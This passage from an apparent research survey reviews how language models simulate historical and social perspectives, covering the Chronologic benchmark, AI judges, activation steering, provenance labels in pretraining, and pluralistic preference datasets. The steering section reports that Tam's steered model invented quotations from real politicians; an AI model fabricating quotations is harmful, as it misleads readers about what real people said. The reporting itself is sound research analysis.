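One question was whether large smooth-bore guns still had a future, from the perspective of a US Army engineer in 1861. The two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer had −1.65. By the formula, even the weaker authentic passage would beat GPT-4o's answer about 95% of the time. GPT-4o wrote that both types of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This probably lowered its score, because the judge's instructions warned against answers that showed too much knowledge of the future of rifled guns.

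Finally, the team converts strengths to scores on a scale where authentic answers average 90. GPT-4o got about 16 out of 100 for its answer about the guns. The table gives the overall results, including date fidelity, which measures how closely the style of a model's answers fits the requested date.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
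| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |

Here the recent commercial models, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, do far better than Talkie. They nearly solve the gap-filling and knowledge questions, but their best writing score is 71.7, well below the 90 for authentic answers.

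The 2025 results for GPT-4o are out of date. Its answers in *Chronologic* sounded on average 79 years too modern, which fits what Underwood and his colleagues had found earlier. GPT-6 Astra's average error is only four years. A general model once seemed to need fine-tuning to match the style of a given date, but a prompt is now enough.

But even the best models exaggerate. The characters they write for nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not, and the women can be implausibly pious. When the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2026) announced the project behind the benchmark, Underwood said that models asked to represent the past "often produce caricature and pastiche". A model told to talk like a Victorian will use elaborate sentences and discuss propriety, although most Victorians didn't usually do either.

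Talkie scored low partly because it has trouble following instructions. Its developers tuned it for conversation, but it still struggles with tasks as complicated as filling a gap in the middle of a passage. It did better than GPT-4o on the writing tasks.

Talkie's corpus also doesn't give it one clear perspective, because a cutoff excludes later text but doesn't teach a model to tell 1850 from 1920. On one benchmark, Talkie's answers sounded almost 13 years too modern on average, perhaps because publishers produced more books towards the end of the century the benchmark covers. But when Nelson and Einhorn questioned it to find out which period it represented, its answers seemed to reflect the assumptions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries more than those of 1930.

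### What did fine-tuning and context change?

*Chronologic* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers from 160 other period books. This made the model sound much more authentic but reason less well. Its date fidelity rose from 65.8 to 98.9 and its writing score from 44.0 to 53.8. But its score on filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9, even though the fine-tuning examples included such questions, and its knowledge score fell by about six points. GPT-5.4, without this fine-tuning, scored higher on all three kinds of question and came close on date fidelity.

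In another experiment, the team shuffled the descriptions of whose perspective to answer from, so GPT-5.4 might get a question about theosophy with the description of an engineering textbook. Its scores dropped by 6 points on filling gaps, 7 on knowledge and reasoning, and 14 on writing, so the descriptions do guide the model, especially when it writes from a perspective. But it kept about 80% of its usual writing score with the wrong description, so much of that score doesn't depend on the stated perspective. Some questions contain their own clues, such as the names of characters, which would help explain this.

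A prompt can also lead a model to abandon what it has learned. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on everyday situations in 75 present-day countries. In one example, an Indonesian host is given a wrapped present and, according to the study's source, should put it aside to open later. Google's Gemma 3 gave advice that fitted the local custom in 63.2% of situations when the prompt named only the country, but in only 16.2% when the prompt also stated the opposite custom as a fact.

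The models still had the right information. When Arif and colleagues blocked Gemma's later processing from drawing on the words of the false statement, in a smaller set of situations, the share of fitting answers rose from 14.2% to 66.5%. A false statement in a historical prompt could easily mislead a model in the same way. A researcher who describes Victorians as prudish may get prudish Victorians in reply, whatever the model has learned from Victorian writing.

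### Which score does a researcher need?

Free generation shows that a model can produce at least one suitable answer, perhaps after lengthy reasoning. This may be enough for a chatbot in a history class. Likelihood scoring tests whether a model's probabilities resemble those of writing from the period, which matters more for research.

Suppose 70% of writers in some group supported a reform and 30% opposed it. A chatbot that always wrote in favour of the reform could get full marks on a test of free generation, since each answer would be plausible. But a historian would learn nothing about the opponents from its answers. To study the disagreement, the historian needs a model that assigns the two positions probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3.

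*Chronologic* proposes an experiment of this kind, in which a researcher takes pieces of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measures how likely each one is in different decades, countries and genres. Some behaviour that conduct books condemned may already have been normal in novels. The experiment requires a model that returns a reliable probability for any passage. Researchers can get such probabilities from open-weight models, which they can run themselves, but companies often don't provide them for commercial models. The probabilities are also hard to interpret for a model that reasons before it answers.

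Talkie's lead in likelihood scoring makes it the more promising kind of model for this research, even though GPT-6 Astra writes far better answers. But Talkie assigned the highest likelihood to the authentic answer in only 24.9% of the writing tasks and 44.0% of the knowledge and reasoning questions, and the team considers no model good enough yet for the conduct-book experiment.

*Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on how the past differed from the present, rather than period-only models. The 2025 study had suggested that simulating the past might require models without modern knowledge. The modern approach may work because models are better at recognising a convincing answer than at writing one, so they could perhaps revise their own pastiche. When the team asked reasoning models to choose between an authentic answer and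 one of their own low-scoring answers, they picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.

Arif and colleagues found a similar gap for present-day cultures. Given only the country, their three models chose the right behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but described it in open-ended answers only 58% to 75% of the time. Multiple-choice tests therefore make models look better at representing a culture than they are.

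### Can an AI judge period writing?

The free-generation scores depend on Claude's judgement, which the *Chronologic* team checked. On the pass-or-fail questions, Claude accepted a wrong answer 2.7% of the time and rejected a right one about 4.2% of the time. These figures somewhat understate its errors, because the team had already moved the questions on which it made the most mistakes to the partial-credit group.

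Six people compared 90 pairs of answers to the partial-credit questions. They agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with the automatic judge 68.9% of the time. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a human reader, but neither is very reliable on a single pair, since agreement by chance would be 50%. The team deliberately included many close pairs, which lowers both figures.

Averages over many questions are more dependable. According to the team, each 10-point difference between two models' writing scores adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. A difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are too close together to rank on writing, and the 9.8-point gain from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 is also slightly below that threshold.

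Since Claude was the judge, the team didn't test any Claude models. A judge might give higher scores to answers from related models, and checking for this would require a different judge.

Nobody alive today can say for certain how an answer would have sounded in 1880, and small differences in wording can matter. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, whereas a modern model calls it "the primary driver". Every word in the modern phrase existed in 1888, but the phrase allows for other causes, which the textbook's wording does not. The team didn't expect people or Claude to catch all such differences, so it trained two smaller programs to measure style. One produces the date-fidelity score, and the other estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on the second measure from 11.9 to 88.4, and the team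 advises giving that measure little weight because it is so easy to improve.

### Steering a model from the inside

Another way to get a perspective out of a general model is to change its internal calculations while it writes. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then push the hidden state along it:

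new state = old state + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Nelson and Einhorn describe how Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model then kept bringing unrelated conversations back to the bridge. Nelson and Einhorn tried something similar with cats. At a strength of 192, their model gave coherent answers from a cat-like point of view, but at 300 the text became incoherent.

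They hope sociologists might recover social perspectives this way, but consider the idea unconfirmed. The concept of a cat is fairly simple, but the perspective of a suffragist or a factory worker combines many experiences, beliefs and ways of classifying the world, and it may not correspond to one direction.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked directly, the model named the right party for 64.4% of the tweets. But a simple program that read the model's hidden states ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained much more information about party than the model's answers did. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover hidden perspectives.

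Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts. When asked to complete a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, the model praised the policy when steered left and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also invented quotations from real politicians to support its claims. Other results didn't fit either party. The leftward version made up a warning from Barack Obama against adding judges to the Supreme Court, and the rightward version called the idea "a power grab by Trump". Tam gives examples of these changes but doesn't count how often each occurred, and didn't test whether real Democrats and Republicans would recognise the views as their own.

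Surveys make such a check possible for living groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that prompting a model to answer as a member of a group can move its answers in the right direction, but that in many cases they still don't represent the group. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, tried steering instead. To get a direction for each group, they had a model answer questions as a member of that group, averaged its hidden states, and subtracted the average for all the groups being compared. They then simulated 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

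They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and is the building block of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.29 when they just asked the model for answers, 0.81 when they described a person in the prompt, 0.63 when they gave each simulated person a life story, and 0.40 when they used steering. Steering also had the best overall score with the three other models they tested, though it was weaker on questions about personal beliefs than on economic ones.

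This is the best evidence here that steering can improve on prompting, but part of the improvement had little to do with perspectives. Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states because the simulated people's answers were too similar. Llama's divergence rose from 0.40 to 0.57 without the noise, and to 0.67 without the group directions. The directions also come from the model's own impersonations of each group, so they could contain its stereotypes. The team chose which layers to steer by checking which ones gave the closest match to the survey in one model, so the result may look better than it would on new questions.

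A historian who steered a model towards the views of 1850 would have no survey to compare it with, so would have to test it on writing from the period.

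## Can a single model keep many perspectives apart?

With steering, developers look for a perspective in a model after training has mixed everyone's writing together. They can instead keep track of sources during training by putting a provenance label at the start of each document. The model then learns p(text | source), the probability of a text given its source, instead of p(text), its probability in the corpus as a whole. A user can then supply a label to sample from the model's distribution for that source.

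### How a label changes what a model learns

The change to training is small. An article from a Kenyan newspaper might start with the newspaper's web address, then "Kenya" and "Africa", then the headline and the text. The model reads the label, but developers usually train it only to predict the words that follow:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | label, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the document's t-th token, and a lower loss means the model gave the real text a higher probability. The model can ignore the label and learn from both sources where their writing is the same, and use the label to tell them apart where it differs.

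If the user leaves out the label, the model has to work out the source from the prompt. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, describe this with a formula, which for a list of separate sources is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s) × p(s | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and the sum runs over every source s. The pooled model in the earlier example did the same thing when a telltale phrase raised its estimate from 0.13 to only 0.31. With a label for group B, the model doesn't have to guess the source, and its estimate is 0.7.

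Higuchi and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences from 32 sets of grammar rules, with labels that identified the rules. Labels improved the models' average predictions only when the models also received them at test time. Without labels, a model trained on the fullest labels never completed a sentence grammatically from its first five tokens, while an ordinary model succeeded 81% of the time. With 25 tokens, the two were about equal. This is probably because a model that often gets the label in training has less practice at working out which set of rules a sentence came from.

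### One dated model against nine yearly models

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used dates as labels. They wanted to stop models from averaging over facts that change, such as which basketball team LeBron James plays for. Their corpus had a million news articles from each year, and they compared three ways of training on the articles from 2010 to 2018:

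- one model that saw all the articles without dates;
- nine models, each trained on the articles of a single year;
- one model that saw all the articles, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text.

The models had to fill in names and dates missing from news sentences and complete statements whose right answer depended on the year. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely their answers matched the right ones. For 2019 and 2020, which none of the models had trained on, the team used the 2018 model to represent the yearly set.

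| Training | Parameters (billions) | News, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 0.74 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Nine yearly models | 6.6 | 33.4 | 28.5 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| One model with dates | 0.74 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The yearly models were best at filling in the news of their own year, but they had the highest perplexity because each was trained on only a ninth of the articles. The dated model had the same number of parameters as the undated one and did better on every measure. When asked which office Theresa May held in 2014, the dated model correctly returned Home Secretary, while the undated model returned Prime Minister, an office she took up in 2016.

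Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that a publication date is only a rough guide to the period an article describes, because a newspaper can cover events from long ago or plans for next year. Other provenance labels, which record where a text came from, have a similar weakness, because a newspaper can quote people it disagrees with and its writers can disagree with one another. If groups A and B both wrote for the same newspaper, a model given that newspaper's name as a label would return an average of the two groups' views.

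A date label also can't replace a training cutoff. When a user asks the dated model about 2012, it answers with parameters that were also trained on articles from 2018, so later facts may leak in. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a compromise that combines language models for different periods and switches off those from after the date of the question. On questions about changing facts, it did about 3% better than general models of similar size.

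### Web addresses as labels

Web crawls usually record the address of each page, so it is a readily available label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. They credit the idea of steering a model with source labels to CTRL, a model from 2019, but their main aim was to make training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with these labels matched the average score of one trained without them while using 33% less text.

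Gao and colleagues left out the labels for the last 10% of training. A model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when they gave it no labels, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The model with the unlabelled final stage averaged 56.7%.

The labels also changed the model's behavior. It scored 53.6% on a test of common sense when given the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% when given the address of a trivia website. It produced less toxic text with Wikipedia's address than with no address. These results suggest that, instead of using the block lists that removed so much African American English from C4, developers could keep a wider range of writing in the corpus and use labels to control which kind the model imitates. However, the model could then also imitate the offensive sources on request.

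Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string of characters, and the average score stayed the same. The labels therefore only need to show which documents belong together to produce this benefit. Historians could label texts by newspaper or publisher without first describing each one's perspective.

The evidence that labels reduce the amount of training text a model needs is mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that full web addresses reduced it but labels for quality, topic or format did not. The benefit on standard tests appeared only when the prompt included worked examples, and they could not reproduce the results that Gao and colleagues reported for their own method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels speed up training but coarse ones make no noticeable difference. Topic and format labels did help Fan and colleagues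 steer their model, which matters more than training speed for comparing perspectives.

Fan and colleagues also tried exaggerating a label's effect:

new probability ∝ p(word | no label) × [p(word | label) / p(word | no label)]^γ

When γ is 1, this is the labelled model's probability. They mostly used 1.5. In the earlier example, the probability was 0.13 without a label and 0.7 for group B, so a γ of 1.5 would raise B's to about 0.90. This may make generated text more distinctive, but it makes a habit shared by most of B's writers look nearly universal among them. Fan and colleagues warn that the results are no longer faithful probabilities, so a historian measuring B's usage should leave γ at 1.

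Developers have started to use labels in large models too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training documents carried labels for content type, language, domain and source. Its developers also did this to make training more efficient, not to compare perspectives.

### A controlled test with news from four continents

*Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the most direct test of whether labels can help a model keep places apart. The paper introduces MAPLE, a family of models trained from scratch on English-language news from 17 countries in Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Some models learned from one continent and others from all four, with or without labels for web address, country and continent. Every model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

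Labels made news easier to predict. The four-continent model with labels had lower perplexity than the one without them on the news of every continent. In a separate pair of models with 1 billion parameters and a slightly different design, Mukherjee and colleagues measured each combination of training and testing:

| Training | Perplexity, labels at test | Perplexity, no labels at test |
|---|---|---|
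| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Adding labels only at test time lowered perplexity slightly, from 9.97 to 9.85, and training on them as well lowered it to 9.33. But the model trained on labels did worse than the ordinary one when the labels were missing, as the experiments with artificial grammars would suggest.

The labelled four-continent model also came close to the labelled continent-only models on their own continents. The continent-only models were often slightly better there, but the gap was smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 500 million. On a mixture of news from all four continents, the four-continent model was much better than any of them. This is a good result given that its 41.9 billion training tokens were divided among four continents, while each continent-only model was trained on the same number of tokens from one.

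### Can the model switch its answer with the country?

Mukherjee and colleagues also wrote questions whose right answer depends on the country, because low perplexity doesn't show that a model will give different answers for different countries. One question asks for the paired names of two kindergarten years in news about a province expanding full-day classes. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The model gets the question twice, once with each country's labels. It switches correctly if it prefers the Canadian answer under the Canadian labels and the American answer under the American labels.

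There were 1,700 such pairs. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and the team filtered them by checking the answers against web sources. Three people then reviewed a sample of 50 pairs and accepted 46 by majority. Some accepted questions are imperfect. For example, the word "province" in the kindergarten question hints at Canada.

The comparison is fairest when both models get labels at test time, because they then differ only in training. In that comparison, training on labels raised correct switching from 6.04% to 7.78% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.36% to 24.13% at 3 billion.

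These gains are small, about 30 and 47 more pairs out of 1,700. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs, and gains this small could be partly luck. Even the larger model failed to switch correctly on about three quarters of the pairs. The two sizes are also hard to compare because the larger models received a clearer prompt, which told them to answer only for the named country.

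Most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained without labels achieved almost nine tenths of the labelled model's score when the prompt included them. A model that never gets labels can't switch, because its input is the same question both times. General models could also switch when given labels only at test time. For the 3-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the labels raised correct switching by 16.2 and 25.3 points. These results show that a model can follow a country label without special training, though the comparison with MAPLE isn't controlled because Llama and Qwen were trained on far more text.

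Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains from a different comparison, between models that had labels in both training and testing and models that had them in neither. On questions that leave out the country, the share of right answers for the intended country was higher with labels, by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion. These gains combine the effect of training on labels with the benefit of being told which country the question is about.

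When the team deliberately gave the models wrong labels, accuracy fell, and it kept falling as the share of wrong labels grew. The models therefore use the labels, just as GPT-5.4 used the descriptions of perspective that the *Chronologic* team shuffled.

### Which label matters most?

The web address accounted for most of the improvement in predicting news. A model with only addresses did almost as well as one with address, country and continent labels, and adding just the country or continent to the address changed little. Labels for country or continent alone helped less.

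One reason is that 42.7% of the addresses contained a country code, such as the ".uk" at the end of a British address. An address also identifies the news outlet, which a country label doesn't. This matters for research on perspectives because two newspapers in the same country may disagree about almost everything. A historian who knows each newspaper's title should therefore keep it in the label, even if the study is about countries.

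To test whether the models represent place internally, Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a simple program to identify an article's country from a model's hidden state. It was right 89.5% of the time for the model with web addresses and 52.0% for the model with no labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program read the first model's hidden state at the end of the label, where the address itself could reveal the country.

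A smaller test compared the next words that a model predicted under American and British addresses. Its six prompts included choices between "quarterback" and "striker" after a mention of "football", and between "gas" and "petrol" for what a driver might buy. The addresses shifted the predictions as expected, but six prompts are too few to show how well this works across a whole vocabulary.

### Do the labels carry opinions and values?

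Most of the questions the team wrote are about facts, such as the names of institutions, and a model can answer those correctly without capturing how people in a country think. The team therefore also used six outside benchmarks, some of which cover opinions and social norms. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, which covers opinions in different countries; 5.1 points on NormAd, which covers judgments about social norms; and 13.5 points on BLEnD, which covers everyday cultural knowledge.

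These gains again come from comparing labels at both training and test time with labels at neither. But adding labels only at test time changed general models' accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA by between −2.1 and +0.4 points, so training on labels probably accounts for much of MAPLE's gain there. The evidence for this is weaker for social norms, because the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 gained 9.6 points on NormAd from labels at test time alone.

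WorldValuesBench is closer to what a historian would need, because its score measures the distance between distributions of answers. On this benchmark, the labels made almost no difference at 3 billion parameters. A model can therefore become better at choosing the expected answer for a country without better matching the range of answers people there give.

A further test used a map that places countries according to their answers to the World Values Survey. With labels, the average distance between the models' answers and the requested country fell from 6.91 to 1.42 at 1 billion parameters and from 5.79 to 2.61 at 3 billion. But the requested country was among the three nearest for only 3 of the 15 countries tested, the number expected by chance. The labels seem to have moved the models' answers into the range of real countries without reliably moving them towards the right one. Mukherjee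 and colleagues describe the result as a move in the right direction, not as recovery of a particular country's values.

Larger models may do better, since switching improved with size, but the team lacked the computing power to train any with more than 3 billion parameters. News is also a limited source, because reporters often follow similar conventions wherever they work. Labels on diaries, sermons or forum posts might separate values more clearly, or less clearly if the labels were vaguer, but MAPLE does not show which.

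### Can a label replace missing text?

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models with one of the four continents left out. Whichever continent they removed, perplexity rose on news from that continent and on the mixture of all four, with or without labels. A label such as "Africa" can't replace African news that is missing from the training data.

Leaving out America did the least damage, perhaps because the other continents' news covers many of the same subjects. Models trained only on African news did worse on other continents' news than models trained on those continents' news did on African news. This may be partly because the African articles mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations that appeared elsewhere.

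This result supports Underwood's call for more corpora. Labels help to separate the perspectives in a corpus, but people still have to collect the writing that expresses those perspectives.

### One labelled model or many separate ones?

Training one of the models with 1 billion parameters took about five days on four specialised chips (114 hours for *africa with metadata 1b*, one of the continent-only models, according to its model card). Four continent-only models therefore took about 20 days in total, compared with five for the single labelled model. Training them took four times as long only because the team trained every model on 41.9 billion tokens instead of dividing that amount among the four continent-only models.

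Using one labelled model saves more parameters as the number of sources grows, because separate models would need a new set for each news outlet, while a labelled model can distinguish every outlet in its corpus with a few extra tokens per article. Many outlets would also have too little text to train their own model. Mukherjee and colleagues could not fairly compare even separate country models, because some countries had much less news than others. With labels, the model can apply what it learns about English from large sources to small ones, much as Soni and colleagues' joint model of word meanings did for small newspapers.

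A labelled model can also be updated with little extra training. Dhingra and colleagues added 2019 to their date-labelled model by continuing its training on a mixture of data, half from 2019 and half from earlier years. After 10,000 steps, it matched a model they retrained for 300,000. The model without date labels also learned the new year, but it lost more of its accuracy on the old ones.

When sources share a model, though, it may fill gaps in a small source with the habits of larger ones, so the labelled answers could look more alike than the writers were. A historian who finds a difference between two labels can be fairly confident that the model learned it from the texts, but finding no difference is weak evidence that the sources agreed. Separate models trained from scratch don't have this problem, although those trained on little text will be less reliable. For an important comparison,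 it would be sensible to train separate models for the two or three sources that matter most and check whether they differ in the same way as the labelled answers.

Separate models are also easier to withdraw. If a community no longer wants researchers to use its writing, the researchers can delete that community's model and keep the rest. Deleting a label from a shared model would leave the influence of the community's writing in the parameters, and the surest way to remove it would be to retrain the model without that text. For the same reason, a team that wanted to keep a model of racist pamphlets on a secure computer could not safely release a shared model trained on them, even if it kept the pamphlets' label secret.

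## How are datasets of people's conflicting preferences built, and do they change models?

Provenance labels distinguish texts written by different people. Developers also train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and people disagree about those too. Some researchers therefore collect these judgments from several groups and record who gave them, much as Underwood wanted historians to do with texts.

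### How preferences change a model

A preference dataset is a set of records of which model answers people prefer. A typical record has a prompt, an answer that someone chose and an answer that they rejected. Developers can use these records to train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to reduce

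loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(chosen) − change in log p(rejected)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and each change is measured from the model's probabilities before this training. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely compared with the rejected one. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting probabilities.

This works well when people agree. But suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the model is equally likely to give either before training. The average loss is lowest when

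p(A) / p(B) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the ratio is 7 to 3, and the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so the minority's answer almost disappears. Training moves the model toward this ratio, though developers usually stop before it gets there.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that when every comparison counts equally, the most common kinds dominate training.

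Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured this effect in a controlled experiment. They took American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three models on these sets with several methods and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's majority.

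On reworded training questions, all the methods exaggerated the imbalance in the training set. A model trained mostly on one group's answers matched that group more often than the training set did. The same happened when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of only their most likely answers. But when the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mixture in the training set.

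The exaggeration can be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues took models that already favoured one party and trained them again on new mixtures of answers from both parties. Fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of example answers brought every model back to the middle. With DPO, an even mixture left the models about where they were, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. A developer who trains a biased model on a balanced preference dataset may therefore change it very little.

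### What should a pluralistic model do?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

- **Showing the range of reasonable answers** (Overton pluralism). The model explains the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping the current access for cars.
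- **Adopting a requested perspective** (steerable pluralism). A user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the model gives an answer that follows from that priority.
- **Matching a population's spread of answers** (distributional pluralism). If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives these answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

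Showing the range of reasonable answers suits a chatbot that gives advice, but someone has to decide which ones qualify. Sorensen and colleagues include answers that "significant swaths" of the population would accept. A later survey, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), defines reasonable answers as those the majority would agree with, which would rule out most minority views. If the standard is too loose, however, a model may present a fringe claim as one side of a real debate.

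Having a model adopt a perspective is useful for customisation, but a broad label such as "conservative" can lead to a stereotype. Matching the opinions of a population is the aim closest to what a historian needs, but it requires a known population and data on what its members think. It also makes a model repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

A model can also match a whole population well while making serious errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that 50% of the population chooses A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

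Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard preference training can make models match populations less well. One remedy they suggest is pretraining on more text from the population in question, which is close to Underwood's proposal. The three datasets below start from people's judgments instead.

### Community Alignment: giving people a real choice

People can express a preference only if the answers on offer differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the dataset can't record that anyone wanted a religious one.

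To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared people with models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with samples nationally representative in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as one for help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The team picked the other three by hand so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced.

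Most of the requests tested two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues gave each choice 0 points if it was at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it was at the secular or self-expression end, then averaged each person's points. They also had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score the answers.

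In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers skewed the other way in Hindi.

Part of the variety among people is probably chance. About 14 of the 20 requests each person saw concerned these dimensions, perhaps seven per dimension. Someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers to seven requests would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. The models' scores were averaged over more requests, so they would vary less than people's scores anyway. But chance doesn't explain why 21 models from different developers all leaned the same way, which is the result that matters for building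 a dataset.

Developers usually get candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues did this, on average only 15% of the sets of four answers included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

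To solve this, they asked the model for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

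The team then tested whether the new candidates made preferences easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and had GPT-4o pick the candidate that best fitted a chosen value, such as traditional values. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. The rate was little more than the 50% expected by chance with ordinary candidates, even when these came from 21 models. It rose to about 70% to 90% with the new candidates, which came from a single model.

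These figures show that varied candidates make it possible to train a model towards a value. They don't show that real people preferred the result, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the trained models. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for both so that only the candidates would differ between the experiments.

The dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, who were from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey respondents but were different people. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, almost all in English. Half of Community Alignment's annotators completed at least 26 conversations, so researchers can study individuals as well as groups. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets researchers see how they disagreed. Annotators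 explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons.

### PLURAL: turning a survey into preferences

Hiring annotators in dozens of countries is expensive, but social scientists have already surveyed people around the world about their values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) builds on the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. It uses the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that are about how people ought to live, and leaves out those about facts or personal habits. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 people from each sampled to match the country's mix of sex, age and education.

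A survey answer is too short to train a chatbot, so the team had language models expand it in two steps:

1. A model received a person's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with a short reply that the person would probably like and one that they would probably dislike.
2. A model expanded each short reply into a full answer that took the same position.

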